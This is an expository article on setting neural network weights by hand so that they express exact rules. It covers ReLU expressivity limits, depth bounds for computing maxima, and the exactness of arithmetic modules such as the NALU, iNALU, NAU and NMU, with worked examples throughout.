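# Setting a Neural Network's Weights by Hand to Express an Exact Rule, and When That Makes the Network Interpretable

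## What it means for weights to express a rule

A neural network is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The architecture is the fixed layout of the formula, and together with the weights it determines the output for every input. Usually, a computer searches for weights that give good answers on a collection of examples. But a person can also choose them by reasoning from a rule the network should follow, and for some networks can find weights that provably make the network compute the rule exactly on every input the rule covers. Researchers who study neural arithmetic logic modules, which are small trainable networks for operations such as addition and multiplication, define an interpretable network as one for which this is possible.

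Setting weights by hand is older than training them. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) chose the thresholds and connections of units that fire when enough of their inputs fire, and gave a "workable procedure for constructing nervous nets to order" from logical formulas.

### Weights, training and tests

The formula y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a very small neural network with two inputs and two weights. It adds its inputs when the weights are 1 and 1, subtracts the second from the first when they are 1 and −1, and averages them when they are 0.5 and 0.5. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) describe the general case in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. An architecture with p weights has a weight space, the set of all lists of p real numbers, and each point in that space is one network computing one function.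 Practical networks stack weighted sums in layers and apply a simple nonlinear function between the layers, because a stack of weighted sums alone is equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Training searches for weights that fit examples. Suppose the two-weight network starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.8 and is trained to add using one example, the inputs 2 and 3 with the answer 5. Its output is 3, so the loss, measured here as the squared difference, is 4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. With a step size of 0.01, the first step changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.92 and the output to 3.52. Repeating the step reduces the loss to zero, at weights of about 0.61 and 1.26. The network now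 gets its example right but hasn't learned addition, since it outputs 7.3 instead of 11 for inputs of 10 and 1. A second example, with the inputs in a different proportion, would rule out every pair of weights except 1 and 1.

In larger networks, many different settings of the weights will fit any finite set of examples. So researchers also test a network on inputs that were not in its training set. An in-range test draws these inputs from the same range as the training examples, while an out-of-range test, or test of extrapolation, draws them from outside that range. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) gives the example of training on numbers from 0 to 10 and testing on numbers from 11 to 20.

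A good score on inputs within the training range is weak evidence that a network computes the rule. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network of ten units on samples of x² between −1 and 4. Its error reached 0.27 and was zero only at isolated points, where the network's graph crossed the parabola. More data could not have made the network exact, because the graph of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces and a parabola has none. Beyond the last training example, the network's output continues in a straight line while x² curves away, so a test outside the training range quickly reveals the difference. Passing such a test is better evidence, but it still covers only the inputs tested.

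### The definition

Mistry and colleagues write the network as y = f_θ(x), where θ is all its weights. Their standard for interpretability is stricter than a good score: someone must be able to set θ so that the module provably expresses the relation between x and y. They explain that the expression the module computes, once written out, must hold "for all valid inputs".

Their first example is addition. Setting the weight vector of the two-weight network above to [1 1] makes the output 1·x₁ + 1·x₂, which equals x₁ + x₂ for any two numbers. This line of algebra proves that the network adds correctly, so no test data is needed. A training run might well produce the weights [1.001 0.999] instead. The output would then be off by 0.001 × (x₁ − x₂), which is at most 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 10 and would pass most tests. With inputs of one million and zero, the answer would be off by 1,000.

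The second example is force = mass × acceleration. The module now multiplies, and a weight of 1 includes an input in the product while a weight of 0 leaves it out. With both weights at 1, a mass of 3 and an acceleration of 2 give a force of 6. If the module also received a temperature, a weight of 0 would remove it. A physics student could say what every part of the calculation means: the two inputs are the physical quantities, the weights select the operation, and the result is the force. Mistry and colleagues call this decomposable transparency, a term from Lipton's work on interpretability. The weight vector is [1 1], the same as for addition, so weights express a rule only together with an architecture.

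The valid inputs need to be stated for each rule. For addition they are all real numbers, while for a rule about digits they may be just 0 to 9. Computers also round, so even perfect weights give slightly wrong sums for some inputs. Mistry and colleagues allow for this by counting a module as successful out of range if its only remaining errors come from the hardware's numerical precision.

Because the definition uses the word "can", a module meets it even before training, with random weights, as long as suitable weights exist somewhere in its weight space. But the same primer defines the field in terms of networks that extrapolate "when parameters are appropriately learnt whilst expressing an interpretable solution". This second definition concerns weights that training has found and a person can understand, rather than weights that someone could set.

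### Three separate claims

Whether exact weights exist is a mathematical question about an architecture and a rule. Whether training finds them also depends on the examples, the starting weights and the search method. Whether a person can read the rule from them depends on the person too, and on how much work counts as reading. These three questions need different evidence.

Weights that express a rule exactly can exist even when training does not find them. PARITY is the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak set the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by hand so that it solves PARITY for strings of any length. Their implementation made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but the transformers they trained on PARITY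 did not learn it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) treats this as one case of a wider gap between the functions transformers can express and those they learn efficiently.

A failed training run is not enough to determine why training failed. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) list some possible causes in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*: the model may be so large that it overfits its examples, gradient descent may be unable to cross a rugged loss landscape, or there may be no weights that compute the function at all. They prove that no such weights exist for PARITY in single-layer transformers. Anyone training one of these on PARITY would see much the same accuracy curve as Chiang and Cholak did with networks for which the weights exist.

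*Training can find weights that express a rule exactly but that nobody can read.* In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small vision-language model to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic one step at a time. At each step the model receives only an operation and three cells of a worksheet, so there are just 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand checked them all, and the model was right on every one. Conventional code moves the model's view along the worksheet, and if that code is correct, the arithmetic is exact for numbers of any length. The digits the model writes are exact, but the scores it uses to pick them only need to rank the right digit first.

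That model has 10.2 million trained weights and some 873 million that training left unchanged. Inspecting the trained weights will not reveal the rule for carrying a one. As Mohsenvand points out, the check establishes what the model outputs, but not where in the network the output is determined. Finding that out took separate experiments on the model's internal states. For multiplication, they showed that the output is determined at the twentieth of 24 layers, but knowing the layer falls well short of having a readable procedure.

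*A network can be fully readable without expressing the exact rule.* Suppose a network outputs the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880, with the five coefficients as its weights. This is the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function, and it stays within 0.007 of sin(x) between −π and π. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial gives 11.9. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses this pair of functions to show that a periodic rule and a polynomial one can be indistinguishable on the training window and diverge outside it. No choice of coefficients would make the polynomial match the sine everywhere, because every nonconstant polynomial grows without limit and the sine stays between −1 and 1.

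### The identity-function experiment

The question arose because networks could handle numbers well within the range of their training examples but fail badly outside it, even when the underlying rule was very simple. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, took this as a sign of memorisation. To show how basic the problem was, they chose the simplest rule available, the identity function, which returns the number it is given.

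Trask and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of size 8 for 10,000 iterations on numbers between −5 and 5, using a squared-error loss. The networks differed only in the nonlinear function between the layers. For each function, the researchers trained 100 networks, tested them on all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, and averaged the absolute error. A network that always outputs 0 would have an average error of 500.

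| Function between the layers | Mean error, −1,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tanh | 493.65 |
| Sigmoid | 493.15 |
| ReLU | 83.63 |
| PReLU (ReLU with a trainable slope for negative numbers) | 14.66 |
| None | below 0.0001 |

Tanh and sigmoid squash every number into a narrow band, so the output of a network that uses them is bounded, whatever its weights. Such a network cannot represent the identity function on all real numbers. One would expect an error of about 493 if the output rises to 6 or 7 and stays there. Trask and colleagues claim only that "many" of the architectures could represent the function in theory.

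The ReLU network could express the identity function, and the weights are easy to set by hand. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so one unit in the first hidden layer gets weight 1 and another gets weight −1. The next two layers pass both results along with weights of 1, which changes nothing because ReLU leaves positive numbers and zero as they are. The output layer then subtracts the second result from the first. An input of −7 becomes 0 and 7, and comes out as 0 − 7 = −7. Eight of the weights are 1 or −1, and the other 136 are zero. Taken literally, the definition above makes this ordinary network interpretable with respect to the identity function, although training left an average error of 84.

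It is less clear how much the experiment proves about training in general. An average over 100 networks does not show whether all of them drifted somewhat or a few drifted a great deal. Later theoretical work is also more favorable to ReLU. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function correctly at any distance, given enough examples that cover every direction from the origin. Numbers from −5 to 5 meet that condition. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, unlike a network with eight units per layer, but Xu and colleagues also found good extrapolation of linear functions in experiments with finite networks. Even in the 2018 paper, ReLU networks with one hidden layer added almost perfectly outside their training range, though they were noticeably worse at subtraction.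 The safer conclusion is that an ordinary network may or may not learn the exact rule, and that its error within the training range is a poor guide to whether it has.

The networks with no nonlinear function learned the rule to within a tiny error, but it isn't visible in any single weight. Ignoring constant terms, such a network has 144 weights in four matrices, and the only requirement is that the matrices multiply to 1. Infinitely many settings meet this requirement, and the individual weights look like unremarkable decimals. A reader has to multiply the matrices to see that the network computes the identity function.

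Trask and colleagues responded by designing modules whose training favours the weights −1, 0 and 1, each of which stands for a definite operation. If training reaches those values, the module computes the right operation at any magnitude, and a person can confirm it at a glance. Reaching them would therefore make all three claims true at once, which partly explains why later writers treated the claims as one. Mistry and colleagues named this family of modules, and their primer is still a standard reference. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025), which proposes another arithmetic layer, refers readers to the primer for descriptions of the earlier ones.

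Large language models have since become good at arithmetic without such modules. In Mohsenvand's comparison, the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 217 of 220 problems, which were sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. Its three wrong answers were all to long sums, and nothing marked them as wrong.

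## Checking whether a network can express the rule exactly

Whether any weights can make a network express a rule exactly depends on the rule, the architecture and the set of valid inputs, and changing any one of these can reverse the answer. For example, no ordinary ReLU network can multiply every pair of real numbers exactly, but one with 33 units can multiply any two digits. Proving that no such weights exist is also useful, because it saves people from trying to find them by training.

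### Exact expression and approximation

A network expresses a rule exactly if it gives the right output on every valid input, whereas an approximation only has to stay within a chosen error of the right output. The best-known existence theorems about neural networks concern approximation. In 1989 Cybenko proved the first universal approximation theorem, for networks with one hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Later theorems cover other nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU.

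In these theorems, the choice of network depends on the region and the allowed error, so a larger region or a smaller error may require a different network with more units. Outside the region, the network's output can be anything. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical theorems are also only qualitative, so they don't show how fast the error falls as the network grows. Networks with errors of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on may exist without any network having an error of zero, just as 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on approach one third without any of them being equal to it.

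### What ReLU networks compute exactly

Because ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, it is easy to build the larger of any two numbers:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

The maximum of x and y equals x + ReLU(y − x). If y is larger, the ReLU term is y − x and the sum is y. Otherwise, the term is 0 and the sum is x. The network can carry x through the hidden layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), as in the identity-function example. Three hidden units are therefore enough: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(y − x), with output weights of 1, −1 and 1. For x = −2 and y = −5, the units give 0, 2 and 0, and the network's output is −2.

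Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that the functions ReLU networks can compute are exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. With one input, the graph is a chain of straight segments. With more inputs, flat boundaries divide the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

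Every ReLU network has this form because its inputs are linear and its operations keep the result piecewise linear. Adding piecewise linear functions overlays their regions, and applying ReLU cuts each region at most in two, along the line where the function crosses zero. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many pieces. The converse relies on Wang and Sun's 2005 theorem that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of maxima of at most n + 1 linear expressions. A ReLU network can compute each maximum two numbers at a time.

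With one input, a person can read the weights off the rule's graph. Each bend needs one unit, whose output weight is the change in slope at that bend. Arora and colleagues proved that a graph with p straight pieces needs either p − 1 or p units in a single hidden layer.

No ReLU network can compute x² exactly for every real number, whatever its depth, width or weights. By this description, such a network would divide the real line into finitely many intervals and output some ax + b on each. At least one interval would contain infinitely many numbers, all satisfying x² = ax + b, but a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. Multiplication is impossible for the same reason, because a network that computed xy would give x² when both inputs were x.

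Restricting the inputs to a bounded range doesn't make an exact x² possible. The proof works on any interval of positive length, even from 0 to 0.001. It also rules out an exact xy on any rectangle, because every rectangle contains a segment of some line y = x + c, and on that segment xy equals the quadratic x² + cx.

The proof does not apply to some other architectures. Many recent transformers use gated layers, in which a unit passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. In a variant called ReGLU, a unit can compute x · ReLU(x), and adding the same expression for −x gives x² for every real number. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) includes this identity and shows that it also holds for SwiGLU, a smoother variant. A bilinear layer multiplies the two weighted sums directly. *Converting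 MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) notes that each of its outputs is a quadratic form in the inputs, and xy is one such form. For networks without such gates, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-set constructions, gives exact weights for addition but only approximate ones for multiplying two activations.

Changing the nonlinear function can also make an exact expression possible. For example, two units that square the output of ReLU can express x² exactly, because ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)² = x². *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses powers of ReLU to express functions made of polynomial pieces. The shape of the pieces and the degree of the polynomials determine the hidden weights, and solving small systems of linear equations gives the output weights, so the network needs no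 training.

### How close a ReLU network can come to x²

An ordinary ReLU network can still approximate x² extremely well, with weights that a person can write down. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, gave a construction for inputs between 0 and 1. It starts from a tooth-shaped function,

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g to its own output gives a graph with two teeth, and a third application gives four. If g_s stands for s applications, the approximation is

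f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

For x = 0.3, the first three tooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The successive approximations to x² are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.09375, and the true value is 0.09.

The graph of f_m consists of 2^m equal straight pieces that join points on the parabola. Over a piece of width h, the straight line lies above the parabola by at most h²/4, so the largest error is 2^(−2m−2). Each application of g takes one hidden layer of three units, which means that each extra layer divides the error by four. (Yarotsky's networks allow connections that skip layers.)

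| Hidden layers (m) | Straight pieces | Largest error between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00000024 |

Ten layers contain 30 units in all. By the bound of Arora and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph. Training sometimes misses the best approximation that even a small shallow network can express. Rocha and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on x² between −1 and 4, and it had errors of up to 0.27. Ten units are enough for ten equal pieces, which would keep the error to about 0.03.

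Products can be computed from squares, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). For inputs no larger than M in absolute value, Yarotsky divides by 2M to bring everything into the range from 0 to 1, then scales the result back up. The factor for scaling back should be 2M², not the M²/8 printed in the paper. The error is at most M²/4^m. With ten layers per square, this bound is about 0.0001 for inputs up to 10 and almost 1 for inputs up to 1,000.

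The approximation fails outside the chosen range. For any input below 0 or above 1, g is 0 and f_m returns its input, so the network gives 3 as the square of 3, however many layers it has.

### How many layers an exact maximum needs

The maximum of n numbers is piecewise linear, so exact weights exist, but how many layers they require was an open question for years. The obvious network works like a knockout tournament, with each hidden layer comparing the remaining numbers in pairs. It takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, so it uses two for four numbers and three for eight. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a linear combination of maxima, so the number of layers needed for the maximum largely determines the number needed for all such functions. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network could compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers than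 the tournament uses.

There was good evidence for this. One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. The output of a first-layer unit bends by the same amount along an entire plane. But the maximum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ bends at x₁ = x₂ only where x₃ is smaller than both, and no sum of first-layer units can make a bend stop partway. Mukherjee and Basu published a proof in 2017, and Safran repaired a gap in it in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026). Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the whole conjecture for networks with integer weights. In February 2025, Grillo, Hertrich and Loho proved in *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* that computing the maximum of five numbers requires three hidden layers if units may bend only where two of the inputs are equal.

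Three months later, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with a formula that computes the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers. It is half of a sum of nine terms, five added and four subtracted. The first is

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) ).

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. The inner maximum of 2x₅ and x₁ + x₂ bends where the two are equal, which can happen when no two inputs are equal. The result of Grillo and colleagues did not allow such bends. If x₁ is the largest input, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs, so halving gives x₁. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and the result is x₅. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. For inputs of 6, 1, 5, 4 and 2, the added terms are 12, 9, 11, 10 and 9, the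 subtracted terms are 11, 10, 9 and 9, and half the difference is 6. Applying the idea repeatedly reduced the number of hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers to log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one.

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* showed that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of twelve numbers. Its method treats the weights on a large family of similar terms as unknowns and solves for them in exact fractions, so that all the unwanted bends cancel. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gave a proof for six numbers that a person can follow without a computer. In August, Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, still called it "completely open" whether some constant number of layers is enough however many numbers are compared.

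By October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) had settled the question in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proving that two hidden layers are enough to express any continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. One layer is not enough, since even the maximum of three numbers requires two. They gave two proofs, credited language models with substantial parts of both, and had a coding agent translate one into Lean, a proof checker.

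However, a network with only two hidden layers can be enormous. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) calculated sizes for a simplified version of the construction. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas a tournament needs four hidden layers and around 30 units. Zimmermann describes extracting the weights as computationally intractable when n is large, so the proof that they exist doesn't provide a practical way to obtain them. Much smaller two-layer networks may be possible, because Safran's lower bound for them is only about n²/8 units in the wider layer. But an efficient general method for finding the smallest one is unlikely to exist, because *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems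 with no known fast algorithm.

The answer also depends on which weights are allowed. The two-layer constructions use fractions, such as the one half in the five-number formula. With integer weights the original conjecture still holds, so two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of five or more numbers. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, proved that two hidden layers with integer weights can still compute twice the maximum of six numbers.

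### How the valid inputs change the answer

If there are finitely many valid inputs, exact weights always exist, because the network can serve as a lookup table. For a rule with one input, the network can join the listed points with straight lines. This takes a single hidden layer with one unit per point, as *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes. A rule with several inputs can use the same method if the network first combines them into one number, such as 10x + y for two digits.

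For the digits 0 to 9, even the square has exact weights:

x² = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 8)

An input of 5 gives 5 + 2(4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25. The formula fails for inputs that are not digits, giving 6.5 for 2.5 (the square is 6.25) and 98 for 10. Writing a product as a difference of squares, as before, turns the formula into a multiplication table for digits. The product xy is the sum of ReLU(x + y − k) for k from 1 to 17, minus the sums of ReLU(x − k) and ReLU(y − k) for k from 1 to 8. For 7 × 8 this is 105 − 21 − 28 = 56. The network is exact for all 100 pairs of digits and has one hidden layer of 33 units, compared with 100 units for a plain table.

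Matching a rule exactly on a finite list of inputs is a weak requirement, because the nine units that square the digits could produce any ten answers, even random ones, given different output weights and a constant added to the output. A computer's numbers also form a finite list, but a table for two 32-bit inputs would need about 18 quintillion entries.

A ReLU network can express some rules exactly on the integers but not on all real numbers. For example, no ReLU network can output 1 when x > y and 0 otherwise for all real x and y, because its output is continuous and the rule jumps from 0 to 1. For integers, ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 1) computes the rule with two units, because the output can rise from 0 to 1 between one integer and the next. But no ReLU network can square every integer, because its graph is a straight line beyond its last bend, and a straight line cannot pass through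 infinitely many points of a parabola.

Narrowing the range of inputs makes little difference to whether a network can express the maximum exactly. Safran showed how to turn a network that is exact for inputs between 0 and 1 into one that is exact for all real inputs, with at most twice the width.

An operation inside the network can limit which inputs it handles correctly. A module can multiply by adding logarithms, since xy = exp(ln x + ln y), but only positive numbers have real logarithms. Mistry and colleagues report that the first arithmetic module gets around this by taking absolute values, which loses the sign, so it computes −3 × 2 as about 6.

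Division by zero is undefined, so zero must be excluded as a divisor. Even then, a network whose formula is continuous everywhere cannot compute 1/y exactly for all y between 0 and 1, because its output there stays below some fixed limit, while 1/y grows without limit as y approaches 0. Keeping y between 1 and 2 removes that problem, but a ReLU network still fails because its graph is made of straight segments, and the curve 1/y meets any straight line at no more than two points. A module for exact division needs an operation that is undefined at zero, such as a reciprocal or a logarithm.

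| Rule | Valid inputs | Architecture | Do exact weights exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | All real numbers | One weighted sum | Yes, 1 and 1 |
| Maximum of two numbers | All real numbers | One hidden ReLU layer | Yes, with three units |
| Maximum of three or more | All real numbers | One hidden ReLU layer | No |
| Maximum of three or more | All real numbers | Two hidden ReLU layers | Yes, but from five numbers on, not with integer weights |
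| x² or xy | Any interval or rectangle of real numbers | ReLU network of any size | No, only approximately |
| xy | Digits 0 to 9 | One hidden ReLU layer | Yes, with 33 units |
| xy | All real numbers | Gated or bilinear layer | Yes |
| xy | Positive numbers | Logarithms, a sum and an exponential | Yes |
| 1 if x > y, otherwise 0 | All real numbers | ReLU network of any size | No |
| 1 if x > y, otherwise 0 | Integers | One hidden ReLU layer | Yes, with two units |
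| x/y | All real numbers with y ≠ 0 | Any network continuous everywhere | No |

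## Setting weights in arithmetic modules

Most arithmetic modules have their operations built in, and the weights only choose among them. A weight of 1 adds an input or multiplies by it, −1 subtracts the input or divides by it, and 0 leaves it out. Anyone who knows this convention can write down the weights for a simple formula. But those weights compute the formula exactly only if the module's parameters can produce them and no other term in the module's equation changes the result. The earliest arithmetic module meets neither condition, and some of its successors meet only one.

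### The neural arithmetic logic unit

The module that Trask and colleagues designed in 2018 is the neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU. Each output y combines an additive part a, a multiplicative part m and a gate g:

a = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …

m = exp(W₁ ln(|x₁| + ε) + W₂ ln(|x₂| + ε) + …)

g = σ(G₁x₁ + G₂x₂ + …)

y = g·a + (1 − g)·m

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The small positive constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when an input is 0. The gate selects the additive part when it is 1 and the multiplicative part when it is 0.

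Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers themselves. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, rewrite the multiplicative part as

m = (|x₁| + ε)^W₁ · (|x₂| + ε)^W₂ · …

which makes the code easy to see. A weight of 1 keeps an input as a factor, −1 turns it into a divisor, and 0 turns it into 1, which changes nothing. For inputs of 6 and 3 and weights of 1 and −1, the additive part is 3 and the multiplicative part is very nearly 2, and the gate decides which of them becomes the output.

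Because of the gate, one NALU output can be a sum or a product but not a mixture such as x₁ + x₂x₃. Computing that mixture takes two NALUs in a row, where the first passes x₁ along and multiplies x₂ by x₃, and the second adds the results. A weight of 0.5 gives a square root. Squaring a single input would require a weight of 2, which is outside the NALU's range, so an earlier layer has to supply two copies of it.

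### Why a NALU is never exact

The weight W in these formulas is not itself adjustable. The module calculates it from two adjustable numbers, called u and v here:

W = tanh(u) · σ(v)

This form keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and biases training towards −1, 0 and 1. But both functions only approach 1 as their inputs grow, so no finite u and v give a weight of exactly 1, which addition requires. With u = v = 5, the weight is 0.9932, and a NALU that adds one million and zero returns about 993,000. With u = v = 20, the weight is two billionths below 1. A weight of exactly 0 is possible, since tanh(0) = 0. So is 0.5, the weight for a square root, for example with u = ½ ln 5 and v = ln 3.

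Mistry and colleagues describe the G-NALU, a variant that replaces e in these two functions with the golden ratio, about 1.618, to make training smoother. The smaller base widens the gap between the weight and 1, so at u = v = 20 the weight is 0.99993.

The constant ε causes a separate error. Even with perfect weights, the module computes (2 + ε)(3 + ε) instead of 2 × 3, and if ε is 0.001, the result is 6.005. The error matters most for small inputs: with the same ε, the computed product of 0.0001 and 0.0001 is 121 times the true value.

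The gate causes the most error because its value depends on the inputs. Suppose someone sets the weights as close to 1 as possible and both gate weights to 5, to make the module add. For inputs of 2 and 2, the gate is σ(20), or almost 1, and the output is 4. Mistry and colleagues compare this case with inputs of −2 and −2. The gate is then σ(−20), or almost 0, so the module multiplies and returns 4, although the correct sum is −4. For 3 and −3, the gate is exactly one half, and the output is about 4.5 instead of 0. Even for positive numbers, the gate approaches one half as the inputs shrink, so 0.01 + 0.02 gives 0.016 instead of 0.03.

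These faults cannot cancel each other out. As both inputs approach 0, the gate approaches one half, the additive part approaches 0, and the multiplicative part approaches the positive number ε raised to the power W₁ + W₂. The output approaches half of that number, while the true sum, difference and product all approach 0. The NALU can't divide exactly either, because its formula is continuous everywhere. Restricting the inputs to a smaller range of positive numbers doesn't help, because the formula is analytic on positive inputs, so its values on any small rectangle determine its values at all other positive inputs. If it matched the sum exactly for inputs between 1 and 2, it would also have to match it near 0.

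Taken literally, Mistry and colleagues' definition of interpretability excludes the NALU, the module that started their field, for all four operations. In practice the exclusion is less strict, because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(z) becomes exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, so a NALU with u, v and the gate weights all set to 20 adds numbers between 1 and 2 with no error beyond ordinary rounding. Rounding doesn't remove the NALU's error for negative inputs or inputs near zero.

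### Repairing the sign and the gate

Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020), in *iNALU*, kept the general design and repaired several of its parts. Their most important addition restores the sign that the NALU loses when it takes absolute values. The improved module multiplies m by a sign term:

s = (sign(x₁)·|W₁| + 1 − |W₁|) · (sign(x₂)·|W₂| + 1 − |W₂|) · …

An input with a weight of 1 or −1 contributes its sign as a factor, and an input with a weight of 0 contributes 1. For −3 × 2, the factors are −1 and 1, so their product s is −1 and the output is −6. If the module also received −5 with a weight of 0, that input's factor would be 1 and the output would still be −6.

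The sign term makes the output more sensitive to inexact weights when an input is negative. With weights of 0.9, the module gives about 5.0 for 3 × 2 but about −4.0 for −3 × 2, because the sign factor for −3 is −0.8 instead of −1.

The iNALU also replaces |x| + ε with the larger of |x| and ε, where ε is 10⁻⁷. This removes the error for every input whose absolute value is at least ε. For an input of 0, the logarithm still receives 10⁻⁷, but the sign of 0 is 0, so s is 0 and the product is correct. For the same reason, the module returns 0 for 5 ÷ 0. To avoid very large intermediate results, Schlör and colleagues cap the exponent at 20, which limits products to e²⁰, or about 485 million. For 30,000 × 30,000, the module returns about 485 million instead of 900 million.

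In the iNALU, the gate becomes σ(G), which doesn't depend on the inputs, so a person can set it once for all inputs. The additive and multiplicative parts also have separate weights, which makes the error from the gate's leak much smaller. At G = 20, the gate lets through two billionths of the part it is meant to shut out. If an adding module used the same weights for both parts, as the NALU does, then for inputs of 100,000 and 100,000 the multiplicative part would compute their product, 10 billion, and about 20 would leak into the sum (ignoring the cap). With separate weights, a person can set the multiplicative weights to 0, so that part outputs 1 and only two billionths leak into the sum.

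The weights and the gate are still built from tanh and sigmoid functions, so they cannot equal exactly 1. Schlör and colleagues set the underlying parameters to 20 or −20 and give σ(−20) as less than one billionth, but it is about two billionths. With all the underlying parameters at 20, the computed sum of 100,000 and 100,000 is too low by about 0.0008.

### The addition and multiplication units

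Madsen and Johansen took the simpler course of removing the functions that caused the trouble. They split the module in two and used one adjustable number per weight. The neural addition unit, or NAU, is a plain weighted sum:

a = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …

The module keeps its weights between −1 and 1 by clamping, which replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below −1 with −1. Unlike tanh, clamping can reach −1 and 1, so a weight can be exactly −1, 0 or 1.

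Mistry and colleagues use x₁ + x₃ − x₂ as an example of a relation to learn from four inputs. To express it by hand, we set the weights to (1, −1, 1, 0). For inputs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the output is 3 − 5 + 7 + 0 = 5. For any four real numbers, the weighted sum reduces to x₁ − x₂ + x₃, which proves the setting correct.

The neural multiplication unit, or NMU, clamps its weights between 0 and 1 and computes

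m = (W₁x₁ + 1 − W₁) · (W₂x₂ + 1 − W₂) · …

Each factor changes from 1 to the input as its weight goes from 0 to 1. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) describes the two end points as "no selection and multiplication". To multiply the first and third of 3, 5 and 7, a person sets the weights to (1, 0, 1). The factors are then 3, 1 and 7, and the product is 21. The formula contains no logarithm, absolute value or ε, so it works for negative numbers and zero. It also has no gate. To combine addition with multiplication, Madsen and Johansen stack the addition and multiplication units.

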